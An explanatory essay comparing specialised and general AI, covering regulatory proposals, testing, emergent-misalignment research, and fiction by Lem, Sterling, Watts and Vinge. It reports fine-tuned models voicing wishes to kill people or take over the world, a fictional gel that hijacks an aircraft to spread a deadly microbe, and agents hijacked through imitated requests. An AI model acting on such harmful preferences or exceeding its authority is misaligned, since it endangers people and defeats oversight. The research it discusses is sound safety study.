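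This proposal is less strict than building only specialised systems. What Aguirre calls "Tool AI" can be general if it is passive, or if its abilities stay around human level and people remain in control. It therefore keeps more of the benefits. For example, a ban on generality would have ruled out the general models that proved the long-open theorems in 2026. Some jobs that sound narrow also require broad knowledge. Aguirre gives the example of driving. Fairly small systems can drive reasonably well, but driving reliably enough for public roads takes extensive understanding of the world.

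The weakness of the less strict version is that the three properties are hard to keep apart. Aguirre acknowledges that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. A developer might only have to connect it to tools and give it a goal.

### Are specialised systems easier to test?

A narrow system is easier to test partly because it has fewer tasks. If a system makes no mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen trials of one task, a tester can be about 95% confident that its error rate on that task is below one in a thousand. Testing each of a thousand unrelated tasks to the same standard would take three million trials in total. The trials also have to resemble real use, which is harder to arrange when users can ask for anything.

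*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) adds an argument from engineering. Engineers divide a complex system into modules with clearly defined jobs, so that they can test each module separately and give it only the access it needs. An AI model that only has to process the data it receives should have no access to the internet or the webcam, so that anyone who hacks it can do less damage. One of the paper's examples is SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a file. Because it does only this, researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and most modern software relies on it.

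El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that general models are harder to secure. The standard way to protect the privacy of training data adds noise to every parameter, so it harms performance more as models grow. General models also learn from very mixed data, which makes malicious documents harder to spot.

The paper reviews other research and reports no new experiments. Much of the security research it cites concerns a model's size, not how many tasks the model performs. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system specialised if outside users can ask it to do only a few things, and they accept that such a system may have trillions of parameters. A recommendation system of that size would have many of the weaknesses they attribute to general models.

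SHA-256 is also a poor guide to AI because people wrote it to an exact specification. El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that learned systems are hard to specify, and that people may not even agree on what a system for moderating online content should do. They recommend specifying who decides what it should do and how, much as a constitution specifies how to change the law. That could make the decisions more legitimate, but it would not let anyone prove in advance that the system will carry them out.

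Leitão Filho and colleagues tested the specialised approach with a small model of how beams bend. They generated 60,000 problems in Portuguese, each with a solution that conventional software had computed and checked, and trained the model only on these. On 6,000 problems kept out of training, its answers passed every automated check of their structure and numbers. The model sometimes failed to end an answer properly, most often on the hardest problems, where this happened 15% of the time.

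The theory requires a specialised model to show plainly when a question is outside its domain, ideally by refusing to answer. When asked about history, literature and general physics, the model instead produced repetitive gibberish. This is safer than a fluent wrong answer, because the user can see that something is wrong. A question about a flat plate instead of a beam would be a harder test, since a wrong answer might look right.

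The experiment shows that a tiny model can be reliable at one narrow task, at least on artificial problems. Leitão Filho and colleagues did not fine-tune a general model on the same data, so we can't tell whether specialising made the model more reliable. They name this comparison as a priority for future work. The software that produced the training answers is more trustworthy than a model that imitates it. Where people can specify a task this exactly, they may not need a learned system except to read the question.

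Aguirre thinks a safety guarantee requires a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as in other safety-critical engineering, so good test results are not enough. He hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually provide this, for example by showing that people can always shut a system down. Such proofs are currently feasible only for short programs and simple properties. They might come sooner for the software surrounding an AI model than for the model itself, and proofs about that software would help with general models too.

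### When narrow training has broad effects

Most specialised systems today start as general models, and unwanted skills are difficult to remove from a network. Training a model on one task can also change how it behaves on others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an example, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write computer code with security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it.

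The size of the effect depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both copies complete 240 sentences. Another AI model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. One of the sentences was about what the speaker would do if someone betrayed their trust. In the completion from one model's secure-code copy, the speaker would end the friendship. In the completion from its insecure-code copy, the speaker would threaten the person with a gun and then shoot them.

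GPT-4o again became misaligned. The 12 open models were each trained twice, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the three largest, became misaligned both times. Three others did so once. The misalignment also tended to appear late in training, after the models had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the model's skill at writing insecure code.

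Early stopping worked much less well for medicine. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became more misaligned, and none could keep 90% of the new skill while avoiding this. That is less surprising than the result for code, because a model that has learned to endanger patients will do badly on questions about safety and harm. But seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test of general knowledge.

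Other experiments have found large effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the misalignment rate of Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates between 26.8% and 34.5% on unrelated questions for three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material. These percentages are not directly comparable. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues warn that such rates depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned, and can include answers that reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment. They tested eight models with 13 sets of training data and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

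These experiments show that errors in specialised training data can have effects far outside the specialism. A law firm that tested its legal model only on legal questions would miss these effects. However, the experiments used bad examples, such as flawed code or dangerous advice, so they do not show that training a model on good contracts would make it behave harmfully.

### Specialists trained from scratch

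A system trained from the start on a single domain should be much less vulnerable to emergent misalignment, because the leading explanations depend on something the model learned before fine-tuning. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes it to personas the model could already represent. Consistent with both explanations, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that, before fine-tuning, a model's internal activity in response to a question could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

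The beam model's training data contains nothing about liars or tyrants, so training it on wrong calculations would presumably only make it worse at beam calculations. This is an inference, since all of these experiments used language models with broad earlier training. Narrow training might also offer less protection when the domain involves people, because even a model trained only on court judgments would learn a great deal about fraud, threats and murder.

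Training a specialised system from scratch is also impractical for many tasks. A legal or medical assistant has to understand ordinary language, and most fields have too little data to teach it. A reader of *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* compared general AI to stem cells, which can turn into any kind of cell but are unusually likely to cause cancer. The reader estimated that the body keeps only about one stem cell for every 150 million specialised ones. But every specialised cell descends from a stem cell, just as most specialised language models descend from a general one. A world that used only specialised systems might still need someone to build and guard the general models they came from.

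Developers could try to make those general models safer before anyone specialises them, but so far this looks difficult. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an experiment that varied the models' initial training data. All four versions still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that was least misaligned beforehand.

### Commercial pressure

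Even if specialised systems were safer, companies would have strong reasons to build general ones. Aguirre argues that the largest AI companies hope to capture a significant share of the world's annual economic output of about $100 trillion by replacing human labour. A company that sells only a protein model cannot compete for most of that money. Governments add to the pressure because they fear a rival will gain a military advantage. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe that software companies also profit from connecting their products, since each makes the others more valuable, and customers' demand for agents adds to the incentive.

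*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry in an essay competition, makes the opposite forecast. It predicts that companies will prove they can build AGI but not bother to use it, because a thousand narrow networks will outperform one general system with the same data and computing power. So far, the leading companies have kept investing in general models. The essay also predicts that a system whose weights no longer change could not carry out a long plan, because it would not remember which steps it had completed. Today's agents get around this by keeping a written record of their work.

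Unless the forecast comes true, a company that voluntarily gave up general AI would probably lose business to one that did not, so Aguirre wants governments to act. Developers of systems that are strong in all three of his properties would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for any harm even if nobody proved they were at fault. They could avoid this by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that its safety is guaranteed. He also proposes rules that get stricter with each of the properties a system has.

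| The system is strong in | Before training | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Two | Registration | Approved evidence that major harm is unlikely, and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety plan | Approved guarantees, including a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |

Above a fixed limit on computing power, he would prohibit any system until countries agreed to raise the limit.

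### What a rule would have to measure

A rule of this kind needs a test for generality, and counting a system's tasks doesn't work because the count depends on how the tasks are described. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates posts on a social network. Its task could be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next word", and the model looks more or less general depending on the description. They propose counting what outside users can ask for instead. This is easy to check, but a company could pass the test by putting a filter in front of a general model.

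Aguirre's definition is better suited to the danger. A system is strongly general if it has a wide scope, can do tasks nobody deliberately trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. But a regulator would still have to decide whether to apply the definition to a learning method or to a trained network. Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns board and video games, as strongly general. The same learning method works for many games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and a network trained on chess cannot play Go.

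Regulators would also have to test what a system could do after modest changes. A model that fails at chemistry today might succeed after an afternoon of fine-tuning, so they would need to measure how much data and computing power it takes to learn a new task. Nobody can test every task, and Chollet's warning about tests that developers know beforehand applies here too.

Computing power is much easier to measure, which is why Aguirre uses it as a backstop. He proposes an initial limit of 10^27 arithmetic operations for training. AlphaFold used only about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, so a limit could still allow many powerful specialised systems. But it would have to fall as methods improved. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of general models, after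 five years about 10^25 operations would achieve what had taken 10^27. A low limit on computing power would also not address the dangers of a small biological model, and Aguirre suggests stricter rules for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and passive.

Finally, a rule has to define what counts as one system. Aguirre would add up the computation of every network that contributes to an answer, so a company could not avoid the limit by dividing a large model into small ones. Generality can't be added up in this way, because two narrow systems may do nothing new together, or one may supply what the other lacks. Users can also connect the systems after a regulator has approved each one.

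## What fiction about specialised and general minds illustrates

Connecting narrow systems can produce abilities that none of them has alone, and science fiction writers have imagined the results since at least the 1960s. Stanisław Lem, Bruce Sterling, Peter Watts and Vernor Vinge each built a plot around specialised minds that work together. They disagree about how much general intelligence the combination needs, and each plot depends on assumptions that are easy to miss.

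### Swarms that outlast cleverer machines

In Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), the heavily armed spaceship Invincible lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to its sister ship, the Condor. The crew learns that clouds of tiny flying machines attacked the Condor's people and erased their memories. The machines seem to descend from self-replicating ones that an alien ship left behind long ago. The crew theorises that these fought one another until only the insect-like flyers and a stationary kind that looks like bushes remained.

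A few flyers are harmless and can do only very simple things. When threatened, they gather into an enormous cloud and disable their opponent with a surge of electromagnetic interference. The crew attacks with increasing force but eventually gives up, because destroying the machines would disrupt the whole planet.

The novel dramatises the claim that evolution need not favour intelligence. This goes further than the ecologists' point that specialists fit their own niches best, because the flyers also defeat newcomers they did not evolve to fight. Their victory is believable partly because a swarm copes well with damage. An explosion that destroys nine tenths of a tank leaves only scrap, but a swarm that loses nine tenths of its members may still have enough left to work, and the survivors can build more.

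The plot requires the flyers to work together almost perfectly with nothing directing them. AI agents often work together badly, as the teams in the sepsis experiment did. Lem explains the flyers' coordination through ages of war, which would have eliminated any machines that cooperated poorly. He also gives them opponents whose brains and computers are both vulnerable to the surge they use as a weapon. A much less intelligent enemy might have won if the surge had not affected it.

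The swarm only reacts, so it is no danger to anyone who stays away. Near the end, the ship's first navigator, Rohan, enters the machines' territory to look for four missing men. He returns unharmed, partly because he carries a device that hides his brain activity and partly because he stays calm. People could not destroy the swarm, but they could work out what provoked it. In an afterword to the novel, the Polish critic Jerzy Jarzębski argues that the human advantage is the "ability to stop" fighting, which the flyers could never decide to do.

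### An intelligent caste, grown when needed

Sterling's story "Swarm" (1982) takes place in an asteroid inhabited by alien creatures that live like social insects, with a queen and several castes. They appear to have no intelligence. Simon Afriel, whose faction has genetically modified him to be cleverer, comes to study them with another researcher, Galina Mirny. They hope to learn to control the creatures with artificial scents, so that their faction can start its own colony and put the creatures to work.

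Their experiments upset the colony's chemistry, which sets off an instinctive alarm. The queen lays an egg that grows into a new caste with superior intelligence and memories inherited from several species. It tells Afriel that the other castes are only as intelligent as their jobs require, and that it too is just a specialised form with a job to do. Fifteen intelligent species have invaded before. Each time, the colony absorbed the invaders and bred loyal descendants from them to fight any of their relatives who came later. Those descendants lost their intelligence over the following generations.

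In the story, general intelligence is one more specialised tool, which the colony makes only in an emergency. If the colony needed a mind for ten years in every 10,000, growing one only when necessary would save 99.9% of the resources needed to keep one permanently. The Shanghai robotics team similarly called on its larger general model only when something went wrong. But the caste has broad abilities and is specialised only in how the colony uses it, like a general model that a law firm allows to answer only legal questions.

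The arrangement works only if the alarm sounds early enough for the egg to mature. Afriel and Mirny are researchers who plan to stay for years, so the colony has enough time. An enemy that attacked at once might have destroyed the colony before the egg matured.

Sterling also assumes that the new mind will stay loyal. It can think about the nest from the outside and has strong opinions about intelligence, yet it never considers pursuing aims of its own. Heredity ensures its loyalty in the story, but AI developers have no comparable guarantee. A company that switched on a general system only in emergencies would rely on it when it was hardest to supervise.

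The caste also argues that intelligence is bad for survival, because intelligent species last only a few thousand years and then fall silent. This is weak evidence even within the story, because the caste admits that it does not know what became of them and thinks they may have turned into "gods, or ghosts". They may also have learned to avoid the asteroid because the creatures in it are hostile.

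### A preference nobody intended

Peter Watts's novel *Starfish* (1999) and its sequel *Maelstrom* (2001) feature "smart gels", slabs of cultured brain cells trained to do particular jobs. One of them, Node 1211, has always protected a computer network. It learned to let simple files pass and to destroy the more complex programs that copied themselves and attacked the files. From this it learned a general rule that simpler is better.

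Meanwhile, people have found a microbe called ßehemoth at a hot vent on the Pacific floor. It absorbs nutrients so efficiently that, if it became established elsewhere, it could eventually starve all other life. Somebody has to decide which contaminated places to burn, and the plan allows for up to two and a half billion deaths. The governments and companies involved do not trust one another to decide, and some have qualms, so they give the decision to a gel. They pick the gel at random so that nobody can accuse a rival of having prepared it, then train it together and authorise it to act by itself.

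Yves Scanlon, a specialist in the mind whom the authorities are holding in quarantine, asks to speak to the gel. When he asks whether it would feel better playing chess or checkers, it immediately chooses checkers, the simpler game, though it has played neither. Scanlon realises what this means but tells no one, because he is bitter towards his captors and sympathises with others they have trapped.

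The gel treats the microbe ßehemoth and the rest of life as two more systems to choose between. ßehemoth is simpler and wins about 71% of the contests the gel simulates, so the gel chooses it. The gel can't drop its trained habit of destroying ßehemoth's surroundings, so it tries to move a copy of the microbe somewhere safe. According to the opening of *Maelstrom*, people disconnected the gel when an aircraft it had hijacked was two hours from releasing carriers of the microbe into the population.

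These novels illustrate the claim that training for one job can create a preference that spreads to others, much as in emergent misalignment. The gel needs very little general understanding to be dangerous. In *Maelstrom*, an engineer compares gels to autopilots and says that they do not even know the real world exists, and that they are a threat only if an output "happens to be hooked up to a bomb on a fault line".

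Watts had to choose which lesson the gel would take from its old job, since other rules would have fitted its experience equally well.

| Rule the gel might have learned | Result in its old job | Which side it would take later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favour the simpler system | Files pass, attackers die | ßehemoth |
| Keep out intruders | Files pass, attackers die | The rest of life |
| Destroy whatever copies itself | Files pass, attackers die | Neither |

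Nobody could have told these rules apart by watching the gel work on the network, and only the first rule leads to the events of the plot. Goldblum and colleagues found that real neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, but this does not mean the networks would prefer a world with fewer species.

The disaster also depends on a mistake by the people in charge. They choose a gel at random, which protects them from a bias that a rival planted in one gel, but not from a bias that many gels learned by doing the same work. Patricia Rowan, the official who explains the arrangement to Scanlon, is satisfied because the gel has done its job so far. Nobody had tested what it would prefer outside that job, although one question about board games was enough to find out. Nobody kept the power to overrule each decision either, because the gel was meant to take such decisions away from people.

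### People turned into components

Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) is about human specialists. Two fleets meet at a distant star, one from the Qeng Ho, a trading culture, and the other from the Emergents, who already rule three planets. In *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* (Walton, 2011), the novelist Jo Walton describes the Emergents' main advantage, a virus that can control a person's brain. The Emergents use it to make people care about nothing except a speciality, such as translating or piloting, and call this Focus. Walton calls its victims "unquestionably slaves".

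The leader of the Emergents, Tomas Nau, is not Focused. He decides what the specialists work on and uses the results to increase his own power. Focus also tempts the novel's hero, Pham Nuwen of the Qeng Ho, because it would make possible the interstellar empire he has always wanted. *A Finite Future* (2011), another essay on the novel, explains that he gives up the idea because it would do too much harm.

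In the novel, Vinge takes seriously the claim that obsessive specialists under one ruler could outperform people with ordinary, varied interests. The premise requires computers to be worse than people at the specialists' jobs. Vinge told Salon in *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* (1999) that the story is set in a universe where computers cannot improve beyond a certain level and "very large software problems can't be solved". If software could translate the Spiders' language, the Emergents would have much less reason to enslave translators.

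Nau also assumes that Focus leaves a person's skill intact while removing any other purpose. He is wrong about Trixia Bonsol, a Focused translator who is secretly in contact with the Spiders and has plans of her own. Walton found this a complete surprise on first reading. Drexler likewise expected his superhuman translator to do nothing except translate, even though it knew a great deal about human psychology. But as Trixia's story shows, translating well requires understanding what both sides want, and a translator can use that understanding for other ends.

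The translators deliberately make the Spiders seem more familiar and likeable than a human visitor would find them. Nau is in a poor position to notice, because he depends on specialists for his knowledge of the planet. Readers are misled too, because one of the human characters turns out to have written all the chapters about the Spiders, as Vinge confirmed in an interview with Prometheus (1999), a magazine of libertarian science fiction.

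In online discussions, many readers said they would gladly use Focus if it were voluntary and reversible. Walton doubts that it would stay voluntary, since employers might hire only people who agreed to it. Similar competition makes it hard for any one company to give up general AI.

### Who combines the specialists?

In all four plots, simple or specialised parts achieve together what they could not achieve separately. The plots differ in what brings the parts together and who benefits.

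| Work | Specialists | What combines them | Whose ends this serves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Invincible* | Tiny flying machines | An evolved reaction to threats | Nobody's, though it preserves the swarm |
| "Swarm" | Castes of a colony | Instinct, and in emergencies an intelligent caste | The colony's survival |
| *Starfish* and *Maelstrom* | Gels trained for single jobs | One gel that people have put in charge | Its own unintended preference |
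| *A Deepness in the Sky* | Focused people | Tomas Nau and his officers | Nau's |

Vinge's plot is about misuse. The specialists have exceptional skills, but the plan is Nau's, and he would be just as dangerous if obedient machines replaced them. Watts's plot is about misalignment, because the gel pursues something its makers did not intend. It also shows that a specialist can itself combine other specialists. Soon after taking charge, the gel has a second gel installed on the sea floor to simulate earthquakes. The second gel only calculates the damage that an explosion there would do on the coast. It is connected to nuclear bombs, so this narrow job is part of a plan that could kill millions.

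Sterling's characters compete to coordinate the specialists. Afriel wants to direct the castes by imitating the scents the colony already uses. Because the castes respond so readily to signals, they are easy to coordinate but also worth hijacking, and the intelligent caste exists to prevent hijacking. AI agents that accept requests in a shared format have a similar weakness, because an attacker who can imitate a legitimate request may be able to use them.

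Lem's swarm has no leader to overthrow or bargain with, and no central part to switch off. In this respect it resembles an unplanned patchwork of AI agents. The lack of a leader also limits the harm, because the swarm never looks for new enemies, whereas a planner like Nau could have sent it after the spaceship.

### What stories can and cannot show

A story can make a mechanism easy to grasp and expose an assumption that an argument leaves unstated. For example, somebody might believe that a machine cannot defeat people unless it understands them. Lem's swarm and Armstrong's drug designer challenge that belief and show that it needs a defence. A sceptic can reply that such machines could not exist, but that is a dispute about physics and engineering, which evidence might settle.

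In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky argued that a story cannot show that its events are likely. Writers have to entertain, so they prefer heroes fighting robot armies to humanity suddenly dying out, even if sudden extinction is more probable. They also have to commit to details. Yudkowsky parodies a story that doesn't, in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Readers would not accept this in a novel, but an honest forecast has to assign probabilities to different outcomes in much the same way.

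Details make a story more convincing but less likely. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an AI system will carry over a harmful preference from an earlier job, that one in twenty such preferences would be for simplicity, and that in one case in five nobody could overrule the system. The chance of all three is then one in a thousand. These numbers are invented, but whatever the true ones are, Watts's plot cannot be more likely than a harmful preference carrying over at all. But a reader who dismisses the plot as far-fetched still has no reason to lower the one in ten estimate, because the preference could do harm in many other ways.

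In his essay, Yudkowsky also argues that nearly all the evidence for a very specific scenario is needed just to make it worth discussing. Each "bit" of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a claim. A very specific scenario might start with odds of about one to 2^100. After 98 bits, its odds are one to four, and five more bits make them eight to one. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will treat people as the Emergents do is considering that scenario because a novelist wrote it, without first having the evidence that would make it worth discussing.

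In interviews, Vinge gave reasons for some of those choices that had little to do with forecasting. He left anything like the internet out of *A Deepness in the Sky* because his earlier novel, set thousands of years later, had only a primitive version of it. He also left out superhuman minds, although he thought they might well be possible. He thought nobody could know what a world with them would be like, which made it very hard to write about.

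In another part of the novel, a prosperous and well-educated civilisation keeps making its economy more efficient, with goods arriving just in time, until it has so little slack that a small breakdown could cause a disaster. Optimising a system closely for expected conditions could plausibly make it this fragile. But Vinge told Prometheus that he did not know whether his gloomy conclusion was true, and that it was also a narrative tool.

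Experiments can measure how often an effect occurs, which stories cannot do. Watts needed only one gel to learn the wrong lesson, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein could count how many of their models became misaligned. Watts deserves some credit for writing about such an effect a quarter of a century before researchers reported emergent misalignment. But thousands of stories about intelligent machines have appeared since then, and some were bound to resemble later findings. Judging science fiction as a source of predictions would require counting the failed predictions too.

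Yudkowsky's main worry is that borrowed stories stop people from thinking for themselves, even when they know the stories are invented. He noticed this in himself when someone mentioned that Vinge did not seem to expect connecting brains to computers to make people much more intelligent. The person cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in another of Vinge's novels who is technologically advanced but not very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that Blumenthal was fictional.
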